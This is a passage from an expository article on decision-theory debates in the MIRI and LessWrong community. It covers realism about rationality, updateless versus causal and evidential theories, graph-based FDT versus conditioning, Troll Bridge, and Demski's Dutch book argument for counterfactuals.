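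In a later review of Ngo's post, Demski called its target a straw man. He thought his own view, and that of people around MIRI, was closer to the comparison with fitness. Biologists can't calculate an organism's fitness from a simple equation, but they still find the concept very important. Demski wanted a counterpart to the theory of evolution, which explains a great deal using inexact concepts. He suspected that being strongly anti-realist about rationality would hardly change his view of how important MIRI's research was.

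Demski also disputed Ngo's impression that MIRI mostly studied perfect rationality. He said researchers had inherited that ideal from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. He cited logical induction, which describes how a reasoner with limited computing power improves its beliefs. Ngo objected that they wouldn't make much progress by starting from an incoherent ideal. Demski replied that Bayesian decision theory was already useful for choosing between gambles, even in its idealized form.

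Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, cared less about whether a true theory exists than about how precise it could be, because people can build on a precise theory. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can ignore the circuits that do the adding, since the layers in between almost never fail, and engineers can build layer upon layer until they have a search engine. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions close to its subject, such as that overusing antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria.

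*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki entry on the debate, reconstructs Shah's case from three premises: imprecise theories are hard to use two or more levels above their own subject, real advanced AI systems will be at least that far above theories of rationality, and those theories will always be imprecise. Shah proposed that his real disagreement with Demski was over whether any theory of rationality could be precise enough to build those levels on, and he guessed that none could. Demski agreed that this was their disagreement, so his realism was more about whether such theories can be precise than about whether there is a true decision theory.

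Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, defended a view much closer to realism. She argued that people expect simple laws of physics but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, because Africa is one arbitrary continent among countless others. She considered rationality even more fundamental than physics, since it allows people to discover physical laws, and so expected it to have a simple theory too. On this view, the messiness of a particular brain is like the shape of a particular coastline. Ngo replied that mathematics allows people to analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complex than the game. That is a good reply to the step from "fundamental" to "simple", but it doesn't refute Kosoy's other point, that a general theory of minds could be simple even if every actual mind is messy.

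Such a theory need not single out one best decision rule. Another commenter had pointed out that algorithms for multiplying large matrices become more complicated as they become faster. Kosoy thought mathematicians would probably either find a simple algorithm and prove that it is the best, or prove that better algorithms keep getting more complicated without limit. She would count either result as understanding the problem. If decision-making resembles the second case, there could be an exact, objective theory of decision rules but no ideal rule.

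Ngo later moved towards realism. He commented on his old post that his position had changed dramatically over several years and that he now basically endorsed something very close to the outlook he had criticized. He thought people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The purpose of decision theory research determines whether it depends on realism. riceissa distinguishes three reasons for doing it, which are to become less confused, to find an exact theory that could be used to build an agent, and to find an exact theory that predicts what any agent will do. An imprecise theory is enough for the first. Demski gave that reason, and MIRI's staff often did too. MIRI put the subject under its own heading, "highly reliable agent designs". Bensinger replied that the first two reasons both sounded approximately right to him. He expected the work to show that people had been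 using some of the wrong high-level concepts. Rice and Manheim (2022) later developed the analysis into a paper that sets out four main arguments.

By 2020, Ngo and Demski disagreed mostly about method. Ngo commented that he was also very keen on reducing confusion, but he objected to seeking an imprecise theory through precise technical research. He wanted the work to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

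Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and rationality*, sees a tension in the wider community around LessWrong. Many of its members deny that there are objective facts about what anyone should do, but they also debate which decision theory is normatively right. Garfinkel compares them to atheists who enthusiastically join theological arguments. Demski can answer that he is trying to understand what confuses him. This answer would not help Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that FDT is correct and its rivals are wrong. His claim requires some fact for the rivals to be wrong about.

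### Objective limits and free judgements

A middle position is that every agent must meet certain coherence conditions but is otherwise free to make its own judgements. Many people think about probability this way. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain has made a mistake whatever the weather turns out to be. But if one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 40%, both may be reasonable. Agents might similarly disagree, within limits, about what would have happened. Demski later proposed a view of this kind, in which the limits come from Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee the agent a loss.

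The middle position explains what is right on each side of Ngo's conversation with his friend. Since 3 × 17 = 51, anyone who accepts as an axiom that 51 is prime has made an error. Ngo thought that moral preferences were more like tastes in food than like arithmetic. People may also have a taste for consistency, but they can ignore it if their other tastes are strong enough. The friend has a better argument when inconsistency guarantees a loss. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each exchange, a trader can take their money and return them to where they started. But this only matters if they meet such a trader, and Ngo's doubt was about people who are good at avoiding such trades.

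Coherence alone doesn't determine what an agent should choose in Newcomb's problem. Suppose two agents face a predictor that is 99% accurate, and neither knows how it works. One thinks there is a 1% chance that the prediction depends on her own decision function, and the other thinks the chance is 0.01%. With the usual payoffs, the break-even point is about 0.1%, so the first agent takes one box and the second takes two. Both are coherent. Learning more about the predictor's methods might bring their estimates closer together, but they can't observe what it would have predicted if the same function had returned a different output. If agents are free to use their own judgement where the evidence runs out, both choices are acceptable, whereas FDT's supporters claim that only one-boxing is rational.

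Researchers also disagree about which conditions belong on the list. Before the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging, followers of CDT would gladly commit to paying Omega, but after seeing tails they refuse. Bensinger considers such a reversal a serious fault, because agents who take actions they know they will regret can lose any amount of value. A follower of CDT can reply that her preferences were consistent at each moment and that she learned something in between. Both sides can accept the usual axioms of probability, but they disagree about whether an agent's choices must also match the plan it would have made earlier, which is the original dispute between updating and updatelessness.

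### A standard of rightness or a procedure

In a 2019 question session held by the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris on the Effective Altruism Forum, commenters suggested that the two camps were answering different questions. One commenter sympathetic to CDT distinguished a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes a decision rational, from a decision procedure, a method of deciding. For example, "Hedonistic utilitarianism is correct" asserts a criterion of rightness, while tossing a coin is a decision procedure.

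Philosophers who defend CDT usually take it to be the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value. They needn't think anyone should build a machine that always chooses that way. Suppose a designer is building a machine that will face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and the predictor will examine the machine before filling them. Building a machine that takes one box causes the predictor to put in the million. The causal criterion therefore recommends building a one-boxer, though it also implies that the machine will act irrationally when it leaves the $1,000 behind. MacAskill had raised the same distinction in his critique. If FDT was a procedure, he found it odd to treat it as a rival to CDT and EDT.

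The commenter also suggested that supporters of UDT might consider an action rational only if it comes from the decision procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it throughout its life. The commenter thought this criterion would be an important departure from mainstream philosophy but might make little difference to which machines people should build.

Bensinger disagreed that FDT's supporters were only talking about procedures. He wrote that researchers around MIRI cared mainly about the criterion of rightness, and that the word "functional" was meant to emphasize an agent's outputs over the steps that produce them. He thought the standard for a good decision was the same for a brain and an AI, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for a person and a calculator. Bensinger saw the disagreement as being about humans too, because if a new technology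 made it easy to copy people's minds, defenders of CDT could face real twin prisoner's dilemmas and would have to decide whether to defect.

Bensinger placed MIRI's work in what Greene (2018) called "success-first" decision theory, whose proponents want a closer connection between being rational and doing well. Gauthier (1986), for example, proposed that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if a person who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. Meacham (2010) offered the more cautious principle that if followers of one theory can expect to be generally richer, this is some reason to prefer that theory. Greene compared testing a decision theory to testing a drug. Bensinger admitted that Yudkowsky and Soares had done a poor job of relating FDT to this earlier work, which they knew less well than philosophers do.

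Bensinger then argued that a better procedure would not rescue CDT. A follower of CDT who can change her own decision rule should give CDT up, but the replacement CDT recommends is peculiar. Suppose she makes the change on her twentieth birthday and later faces a vote in which like-minded people will all benefit if they coordinate. She will take account of any resemblance between her thinking and her friends' that comes from a summer they spent together after her birthday, but ignore any that comes from the summer before. An updateless agent would take account of both.

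Bensinger called this dividing line an artefact of starting from a flawed theory. But a causal decision theorist has a reason for it, because changing her rule at twenty can affect only what happens afterwards. The line therefore looks arbitrary only to someone who already thinks causation is the wrong test. The example does cast doubt on the commenter's suggestion that the choice of criterion makes little practical difference. If the important resemblances came before the change, designers who accept different criteria would build machines that vote differently.

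Paul Christiano thought that much of the remaining dispute was semantic. He expected a typical defender of CDT to admit that she ought to give up acting rightly if she could, and that she ought to turn herself into the sort of person she would like to be. He thought the two sides differed in how they think about their own reasoning, not in what they believe is true. A commenter replied that the distinctions were real, but that if normative anti-realism is true, there might be no correct criterion, and academic decision theorists would be debating a question with no answer.

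Christiano's reading works best where both sides would prepare the same way and differ only over the word "rational". It works less well for someone who has made no commitment and faces MacAskill's two boxes, one of which contains a bomb. She must either take the box with the bomb and burn or pay $100 to take the other, and calling the disagreement semantic doesn't settle which she should do.

### Three questions about Omega's $100

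In March 2024, a commenter on LessWrong urged Wei Dai to separate three kinds of question, using a distinction from Elliott Thornley. Normative decision theory is about how it is rational to choose, constructive decision theory is about what sort of agent people should build, and descriptive decision theory is about how agents will in fact choose. The commenter expected the three questions to have different answers when applied to updatelessness, and thought discussions on LessWrong were often muddled because people didn't say which question they meant.

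The counterfactual mugging shows how the answers can differ. The normative question is whether it is rational for an agent that has seen tails to give Omega $100. A causal decision theorist answers no, because the agent would gain nothing by paying. But if she were designing a machine before the toss, and Omega were going to examine it to make the prediction, she should build one that pays. Her choice of program would cause Omega's prediction, and a machine that pays earns $4,950 more on average than one that refuses. She can build it and still think that paying after tails is irrational.

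How machines will act depends on who builds them and what they can change about themselves. A machine that follows CDT and learns of the game before the coin toss may rewrite itself to pay. If it learns of the game only after the coin lands tails, it will keep the money. Someone could consistently believe that paying is irrational, that people should build machines that pay, and that many machines will refuse.

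Dai gave different answers to the normative and constructive questions. The commenter had seen no good case that paying is rational and wasn't sure that many philosophers shared Dai's intuitions. Dai replied that he was not sure he wouldn't pay, but saw the problem as "more of an interesting puzzle than having a definitive answer". He was more certain that people should build AIs that pay. The reply surprised the commenter, who had thought Dai was convinced of some version of UDT. Dai pointed out that he had written in 2023 that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. He agreed to some extent that people confuse the different questions. When the commenter suggested that Dai might be wrong about what the open problems are, Dai said he was trying to keep an open mind.

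The constructive question is also easier to ask without a theory of logical counterfactuals. The designer can install either program, so when she imagines installing the one that pays, she is imagining something possible. She also doesn't need an ideal decision theory, since several designs might suit her purposes equally well. But she can't foresee every situation her machine will face. In a new situation, the machine has to compare different outputs of its own program, which is fixed, so all but one of those outputs are impossible.

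## Cutting the graph or conditioning: a division among updateless theorists

Researchers who agree that an agent should choose a policy without updating on its observations disagree about how it should compare outputs its program cannot return. In Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, the agent sets a node in a graph. Dai would rather have the agent condition on a statement about its own source code, an approach closer to EDT.

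### Two ways to suppose an output

Under both methods, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected value. The methods differ in how the agent works out the probabilities.

An agent that uses a graph applies FDT's rule to policies. It sets F, the node for its decision function's output, to a policy. This cuts F off from anything that would normally influence it. The agent then recalculates whatever depends on F.

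An agent that conditions

1. starts from a probability distribution that covers mathematical statements as well as physical ones, including "program X computes policy π", where X is its own source code;
2. discards every possibility in which that statement is false, and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add up to one;
3. reads off the probability of each outcome from what remains.

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% accurate, and an agent thinks its program is equally likely to return either answer. The agent assigns a probability of 49.5% to "one box, and box B is full" and 0.5% to "one box, and box B is empty". Conditioning on "one box" leaves only these two possibilities, so the probability that box B is full rises to 99% and taking one box is worth $990,000. An agent with a graph gets the same figure from the arrow between F and the prediction.

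Cutting the graph requires someone to specify its arrows. An agent that conditions needs no arrows, but its distribution must contain the right correlations between its program's output and everything else. The distribution must also give every policy nonzero probability, which is impossible if the agent already knows what its program returns. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, considers this problem of conditioning on the impossible an important argument for CDT.

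The difference between cutting the graph and conditioning is easy to overlook. In *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, riceissa (2019) sorts nine theories by what the agent chooses between, whether it updates, and which kind of counterfactual it uses. The policy-selecting versions of UDT and FDT have the same entries throughout, including "logical" for the kind of counterfactual. Demski commented that he thinks of the kind of counterfactual as two separate questions, whether a theory is causal or evidential and whether it is logical or not. In his view, people who speak of logical counterfactuals usually mean the combination of causal and logical.

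Another commenter, Chris Leong, asked Dai why UDT needs logical uncertainty at all, since problems such as Parfit's hitchhiker don't seem to require it. Dai answered that he needed it to define what an agent conditions on when it supposes "I make this decision". He expected that treating "I" as a basic term would cause all kinds of problems, so he replaced "I make this decision" with a statement about what a given source code outputs.

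This replacement also helps with a difficulty described in *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017). An updateless follower of EDT who considers single actions wants to condition on taking a certain action in response to her observations, without updating on the observations themselves. She never takes that action in possible worlds where she never makes those observations, but a statement about what program X would return on a given input is true or false even in those worlds.

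### Why Dai's name is not on the paper

Bensinger explained on LessWrong that MIRI called its theory FDT partly because the name "UDT" seemed less likely to catch on and people were already using it for many different things. He also posted a further reason from an email conversation, in which Soares said that Dai did not endorse FDT's focus on causal-style graphs and was holding out for conditioning under logical uncertainty. Soares recalled this as one reason Dai declined to be listed as a co-author, but said he didn't want to put words in Dai's mouth.

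Dai gave his own account in the comments on riceissa's comparison. He found conditioning simpler and more elegant, and he knew of no compelling argument for the graphs. (Demski later offered a Dutch book argument for conditioning.) Dai had also originally specified UDT in terms of conditioning, so people would have wondered what had changed his mind if he had put his name to a paper that focused on a causal style of reasoning. He doesn't mention an invitation, but his explanation fits what Soares remembered.

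Dai also admitted that the evidential style of UDT had unresolved problems, and he was glad for other people to explore the causal style. He disagreed with Soares about where to look for a solution. Soares said he had tried to make the paper's formalization general enough to include conditioning. The paper leaves its "true" operator undefined, so one could define it as conditioning on a mathematical sentence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly describes FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory. But the worked examples in both papers use graphs, and most readers learned FDT from those examples.

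### Carlsmith's question

In 2021, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead, two philosophers at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, discussed decision theory with Demski, Garrabrant and Bensinger. Bensinger published the conversation in August as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Carlsmith began by asking for a case where FDT and updateless EDT lead to different choices.

Beckstead suggested the smoking lesion. Demski replied that followers of EDT and CDT do the same thing there, and warned that this wasn't the standard view. The usual argument for Demski's claim is the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no more. A follower of EDT who knows her own desires therefore smokes.

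Demski also brought up the counterfactual mugging, which a TDT agent gets wrong and a UDT agent gets right. He thought updatelessness explained the whole difference, so the case doesn't answer Carlsmith's question. Garrabrant offered XOR blackmail, the case of the letter about termites, as an easy way to separate ordinary EDT from CDT. He thought one had to "cheat" to separate their updateless versions, by giving the agent strange, non-Bayesian beliefs. He added that all real agents have such beliefs, so nobody can ignore the question.

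Demski's example of a real difference was Troll Bridge, where he said EDT fails and variants of FDT often succeed. In this conversation, he and Garrabrant used "CDT" broadly to cover any theory whose followers evaluate actions with counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities, so graph-based FDT counts as CDT.

### A square and a cube

Carlsmith had been thinking of FDT as roughly "updateless CDT", and he drew the possibilities on a whiteboard as a square. One axis was whether the agent updates on what it learns, and the other was whether it uses counterfactuals or conditional probabilities. Beckstead had been using the same two axes. Demski had already defined both updateless theories in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017). Updateless CDT results from asking a CDT agent to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence, and updateless EDT results from asking an EDT agent to do the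 same.

The table gives the verdicts for three problems, assuming that an updateless agent chooses its policy before the predictor makes her forecast.

| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | take both boxes | refuse | refuse |
| EDT | take one box | refuse | pay |
| Updateless CDT | take one box | pay | refuse |
| Updateless EDT | take one box | pay | refuse |

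The two updateless theories give the same answer every time. The termite letter is the most interesting of the three, because ordinary EDT goes wrong there. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites, repairs cost $1,000,000, and the predictor is never wrong. She sends her demand for $1,000 to agents who will pay if their house is sound, and to agents who will refuse if it has termites. Before any letter arrives, the expected losses are

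- with a policy of paying: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990
- with a policy of refusing: 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

An agent that conditions on either policy still assigns a 1% chance to termites, because its policy isn't evidence about the house. An agent with a graph gets the same 1% because no arrow runs from its decision function to the termites, so both refuse to pay. A follower of ordinary EDT updates on the letter first, and expects to lose $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski writes that he had long considered this problem the main effective argument for CDT over EDT, but no longer thought it favoured either theory, since he wanted an updateless one anyway.

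Garrabrant thought Carlsmith's square left out the most important distinction, whether an agent identifies with its algorithm or with its physical body. He added this as a third axis, turning the square into a cube, and said FDT is mostly about this axis. Bensinger agreed, and thought the paper was meant to favour algorithms and updatelessness but remain agnostic between counterfactuals and conditional probabilities, and that it had failed to make this clear.

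Demski divided Garrabrant's new axis into three positions. An agent can think of itself as one physical instance, as all instances of its algorithm, or as its policy. Someone who thinks of herself as all her instances may handle Newcomb's problem well but still be confused when both boxes are transparent, because there the predictor responds to what she would do on seeing a full box. Demski considered everything except identifying with the algorithm still open to debate. At times he had thought that updatelessness was doomed and that researchers needed another way to justify paying in the counterfactual mugging.

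### Robots that do not know what they want

Demski built a case in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* to show that cutting the graph and conditioning can give different answers even when the agent is updateless. A factory makes two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, and the others value it at −1 because of the expense. All value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this but not which type they are. The part of a robot that calculates the value of an action has access to its tastes, but the part that holds its beliefs does not.

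A smoke-lover with a graph draws no arrow from its decision to the hunter's list, so its chance of being destroyed is 50% either way:

- smoke: 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40
- refrain: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

It therefore smokes. A smoke-lover that conditions has to consider what smoking would reveal about its type. If all smoke-lovers smoked and no other robots did, smoking would lead to certain destruction and be worth −90, while refraining would be worth 0. But if robots smoked only at random, smoking would reveal nothing and would be better than refraining by 10.

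If every robot occasionally tries an action at random, the smoke-lovers settle between these extremes. A reader of the post derived a general formula for how often smoke-lovers smoke. With equal numbers of each type, they smoke at one and a half times the random rate. Smoke-lovers make up 60% of the few robots that smoke, so smoking is worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50, the same as refraining. Nearly all the smoke-lovers give up a pleasure worth 10, though the hunter destroys them all anyway. Demski saw no less-informed standpoint that would help an updateless robot here.

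Another commenter changed the payoffs to produce the opposite result. A smoke-lover gets 10 if it smokes and is later destroyed, −90 if it smokes and survives, and 0 if it refrains. The other robots would never smoke. A smoke-lover that uses conditioning infers that only smoke-lovers smoke, so if it smokes, it will be destroyed and get 10. It therefore smokes, and its prediction is correct. A smoke-lover that uses causal counterfactuals calculates the expected payoff of smoking as 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and refrains.

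This commenter blamed both failures on an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover considers the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but still evaluates that possibility using a smoke-lover's tastes. If it evaluated each possibility using the tastes it would have in that case, it could learn nothing about itself from its choice, and the problem would disappear. That diagnosis seems right, and it makes the original case weaker evidence for graphs.

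Demski suggested a rule that handles both sets of payoffs. The robot would first infer what each action reveals about its type, then compare that action with the alternative while keeping those beliefs fixed. But he found the rule too ad hoc. He also conceded that his robots were badly designed, though he thought they were a fair model of one way humans are ignorant of their own values.

### Troll Bridge

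In *Troll Bridge*, which Demski published in 2019, the difference is harder to blame on bad design. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it because of faulty reasoning. In the formal version, faulty reasoning means that the agent's proof system is inconsistent. The payoffs below come from a similar problem in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, where success is worth 10, failure 0 and the safe alternative 5.

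It seems obvious that a sane agent should cross. But Löb's theorem causes trouble again:

1. Suppose there is a proof that if the agent crosses, the bridge will explode.
2. An agent that finds this proof will stay where it is, unless its proof system is inconsistent and also proves that crossing is safe.
3. So if the agent crosses anyway, its proof system is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
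4. The agent can therefore prove that if there is such a proof, its conclusion is true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

An agent that conditions, and whose probabilities reflect this proof, is certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses. Crossing is then worth 0 and staying is worth 5, so the agent stays. An agent with a graph can reasonably decline to draw an arrow from its choice to the consistency of its proof system. If it is 99% confident that the system is consistent, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and it crosses.

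Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he was never satisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up. In both problems, the agent avoids a good action because taking it would be a sign of some fault the agent can't affect. Conditioning need not always fail here, since Demski notes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that an agent whose reasoning follows logic a little loosely may escape the proof, though only by luck. The graph isn't a complete answer either, because whoever draws it has to know to leave out the arrow. *Operationalizing FDT* tries to make such graphs more precise by defining a "logical do-operator", which works on mathematical facts the way Pearl's operator works on causes.

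### What an agent knows about itself

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski proposes a general explanation of when the methods differ. An ideal agent could condition on everything that influences its decision. It would then learn nothing new about lesions or lists from its choice, and EDT and CDT would agree. A real agent can't observe all of these influences, so some misleading correlations remain, and cutting the arrows into the decision removes them. Garrabrant took a similar view in the 2021 conversation. He considered EDT "obviously philosophically correct" in the way that Bayesian reasoning is. He thought CDT was uglier but better suited to agents with odd beliefs about themselves.

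Garrabrant partly believed that updateless EDT is right for an ideal reasoner, but that pretending to be one can lead to catastrophe. Demski called this "Scott's Paradox". Demski expected better concepts to resolve it, because a true ideal of rationality ought to be a good guide for agents who fall short of it.

Demski once summed up his view in the title of a post, *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The equation relied on pairing CDT and EDT with different rules for how an agent reasons about which of its copies it is. Dai pointed out that the equation was wrong even with those rules, because the three theories differ in how well an agent coordinates with its copies, and Demski added a correction to the post.

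Carlsmith saw a possible drawback to making EDT and CDT agree, and asked whether followers of ordinary EDT would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Demski answered that it depends on how much the predictor knows. If the predictor knows better than the agent what the agent will do, a follower of EDT learns this from experience and takes one box. He thought a follower of CDT would too, on the contentious assumption that she learns about causes only by experiment, because no experiment would show her that the prediction is independent of her choice. If the predictor knows no more than the agent does, the agent's knowledge of its own intentions already accounts for the correlation, so a follower of EDT learns to take both boxes, just as the same self-knowledge leads her to smoke in the Smoking Lesion problem.

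An updateless agent can avoid this by choosing from a standpoint where it doesn't yet know its intentions. Demski acknowledged that nobody knows which standpoint to use, or whether realistic agents have a prior rather than just a series of partly coherent beliefs.

So the missing account of counterfactuals matters less for the standard verdicts than one might expect. Someone who accepts updatelessness can be confident about taking one box, paying Omega and ignoring the termite letter without choosing between Soares's graphs and Dai's conditioning. But the theory remains incomplete, and the gap affects verdicts when an agent doesn't fully understand itself, as people usually don't. One example is a predictor who tests for a gene that the agent can't observe.

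Beckstead raised a practical case of this kind when he asked how many extra votes a person should expect her candidate to get if she votes. Demski said he would look at how strongly her decision correlates with other people's, and how much that correlation changes if she ignores some of what she knows. He added that very few voters let such reasoning affect their votes, so a voter who does should mostly act as though she controls a single vote.

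A commenter on the exchange doubted that any objective fact links one person's decision to another's, and thought the link depends on how a voter models the other voters. He proposed a simple model with ten voters and two candidates. There is a 50% chance that every voter has a 60% chance of choosing the first candidate, and a 50% chance that every voter has a 40% chance. If a voter conditions on choosing the first candidate herself, the probability of the first scenario rises to 60%, and she expects him to get 4.68 of the other nine votes. If she conditions on choosing his rival, she expects him to get 4.32, which is 0.36 fewer. If she instead sets the output of her decision function, she expects no extra votes for her candidate unless someone has drawn an arrow in the graph from that output to the other voters.

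## Abram Demski's proposal: subjective counterfactuals limited by Dutch books

In April 2021, Demski wrote in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that he had felt for about a year that the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled", as long as some remaining mathematics worked out. He argued that researchers should stop looking for the one correct account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, because many accounts can be rational. But he also argued that an agent's counterfactuals should match its conditional probabilities for any act it might really take, since otherwise a bookie can take its money.

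### Looking for rules instead of answers

Demski came to this view partly through Sam Eisenstat, a researcher who used Troll Bridge to argue for CDT (in Demski's broad sense, which includes TDT). For a long time Demski thought Eisenstat's argument achieved little, because nobody could say which logical counterfactuals were correct. He gradually realized that Eisenstat didn't think anyone needed to, because an agent could simply have counterfactual beliefs, as it has probabilities.

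Demski wanted rules for counterfactuals similar to the axioms of probability theory. Demski argues that someone working out those axioms would have done better to treat degrees of belief as subjective, and look for the few rules that any rational set of them must obey, than to worry about the correct degree of belief in every situation. One such rule is P(not A) = 1 − P(A). People can still argue about which starting probabilities are sensible, but the axioms don't depend on the answer.

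Dutch books are a traditional way to argue for the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example for the rule that a logical truth has probability one. Suppose an agent thinks 90 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if some logical truth is true. A bookie can buy this bet from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1, so the agent is certain to lose 10 cents.

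### A certificate bought and sold back

Demski's argument concerns an agent that has two different expectations for the same act. The version below is the one he revised in 2020. Let U be the payoff of the agent's decision in dollars, and suppose that dollars are all it cares about. For an act called a, it has

- a conditional expectation of 10, which is what it expects to receive on learning that it does a
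- a counterfactual expectation of 6, which is the figure it uses for a when deciding what to do

Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to do a or another act, b. The bookie then makes two offers.

1. Just before the decision, the bookie offers a certificate for $1. If the agent does a, the certificate pays U − 6 dollars. If the agent does b, it pays nothing.
2. The agent isn't choosing between a and b yet, so it values the certificate with its conditional expectation. If it does a, it expects the certificate to pay 10 − 6 = $4. The chance of this is one half, so the certificate is worth $2 and the agent buys it.
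3. As the agent makes its decision, the bookie offers to buy the certificate back for 50 cents. The agent can now do a or b, and can sell or keep the certificate in either case.
4. The agent is now using counterfactual expectations. If it did a, it would expect the certificate to pay 6 − 6 = $0, so selling is better. If it did b, the certificate would pay nothing, so selling is better again.
5. The agent therefore sells, whichever act it prefers. It has paid $1 and received 50 cents for a certificate it no longer owns.

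If the counterfactual expectation were higher than the conditional one, the bookie would use a certificate that pays the counterfactual expectation minus U, and the rest would be the same. An agent that used its conditional expectation throughout would not be sure to lose, because if it took action a, it would still value the certificate at $4 and keep it.

The argument covers TDT and graph-based FDT as well as ordinary CDT. If a graph gives a possible act a different value from the one the agent gets by conditioning, the bookie can profit from the difference. Demski pointed out an unwelcome consequence. When the predictor in Newcomb's problem knows no more than the agent does about her choice, a follower of EDT takes both boxes, so a follower of TDT must do the same or be open to the Dutch book.

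The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to doing a. Otherwise the conditional expectation is undefined and the certificate is worthless. The possible loss also shrinks with this probability. If the agent had only one chance in a thousand of doing a, the certificate would be worth 0.4 cents.
- The offers don't change how likely the agent is to do a. Demski suggests making the bets very small, so that they matter less to the agent than the original decision.
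- The agent doesn't believe that accepting a bet would have some strange side effect, such as a disaster.
- The agent bets by its conditional expectations before the decision and by its counterfactual ones while making it.

The bookie needs to know only the two expectations and the probability of a, all of which the agent also knows, so the bookie has no inside information.

### Can the agent see it coming?

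The five steps also work only if the agent doesn't plan ahead. If it knew in step 1 that it would sell the certificate for 50 cents, it could avoid the loss by refusing to pay $1.

An earlier version of the argument suggests a way to prevent this. *Dutch-Booking CDT* (Demski, 2019) uses Death in Damascus, where a CDT agent may be equally likely to go to either city and expect a 50% chance of escape. As the agent acts, the bookie offers a side bet that costs 1 unit and pays 3 if the agent lives. The agent values this at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts. Once it has acted, it realizes that Death will be there. The bookie then offers it half a unit for a promise to pay 3 if it lives, and it accepts that too. The two payments of 3 cancel, so the agent has lost half a unit. Foresight doesn't help, because the bookie makes the second offer whether or not the agent took the first.

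The bookie can use the same method with the certificate. Suppose the agent refuses to buy it. During the decision, the bookie offers the agent 50 cents to promise to pay U − 6 if it does a. The agent will accept, because the promise costs nothing by its counterfactual expectations. Before the decision, however, it values this future deal at $0.50 − $2 = −$1.50. Buying the certificate for $1 and selling it for 50 cents loses only 50 cents, so an agent that foresees all of this still buys. It could avoid any loss by refusing both offers, but it knows that it will accept the second.

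### Objections to the argument

A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* thought the original version worked for Death in Damascus but not in general. He assigned values to the case of the agent that goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. The left path is worth 0, the right path is worth −10, and damage subtracts another 1,000. The counterfactual value of going right is therefore −10, and the conditional value is −1,010. To profit from the gap, the bookie has to persuade the agent to go right, perhaps with a bet that costs 1 and pays 12 if it goes right undamaged. But with this bet, going right is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, so a healthy agent would choose it. Going right is then no longer a sign of damage, and the gap disappears.

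Demski answered by reversing the order, so that the agent would take a bet before the decision and undo it during the decision, as in the revised argument. The stakes would be about a millionth of a unit, too small to affect which path the agent takes. He calculated a loss of nine tenths of a millionth of a unit. A classical Dutch book requires only a sure loss, however small.

A more serious objection is that a deterministic agent may already know what it will do. If a follower of CDT is certain that she will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, her conditional and counterfactual expectations for that act are the same. They differ only for taking one box, to which she assigns zero probability. Demski conceded that the argument doesn't apply to acts with zero probability, but replied that real agents seldom know exactly what they will do, and that CDT is supposed to advise every agent, including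 those that are uncertain.

One reader thought the argument would fail even if the agent occasionally acted at random. Suppose an agent intends to do b and sell the certificate, but has a small chance of doing a by accident. If the accident also prevents the sale, the agent still holds the certificate in the only case where it pays, so it isn't certain to lose. Demski answered that CDT still recommends the losing trades, even if the agent doesn't always carry them out. This is a weaker result than showing that the agent must lose. Demski said a lasting difference between the two expectations seemed "potentially rational but never defensible".

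Another reader suggested that CDT is a rule for making decisions, so its followers needn't believe the outcomes it calculates. The Dutch book still works, because selling the certificate is itself a decision, and CDT recommends it.

A defender of CDT has a better chance of resisting the argument by denying that an agent should bet on its own acts at all. By Demski's account, Garrabrant would say that probability is suited to things the agent cannot affect, so reasoning about the results of one's acts needs a different concept. Demski answered that probability theory already does so much that he saw no need to give up its usual assumptions. A commenter raised a similar objection, asking why an agent should care about losing to traders if nobody in its environment can make such trades, and Demski conceded that this exposed a weakness. He wished for a formal link between Dutch books and more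 practical standards, but thought Dutch books deserved some trust because they lead to rules that people find attractive for other reasons.

### A buyer who pays to avoid a bargain

Oesterheld and Conitzer made a related argument in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in January 2021. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate.

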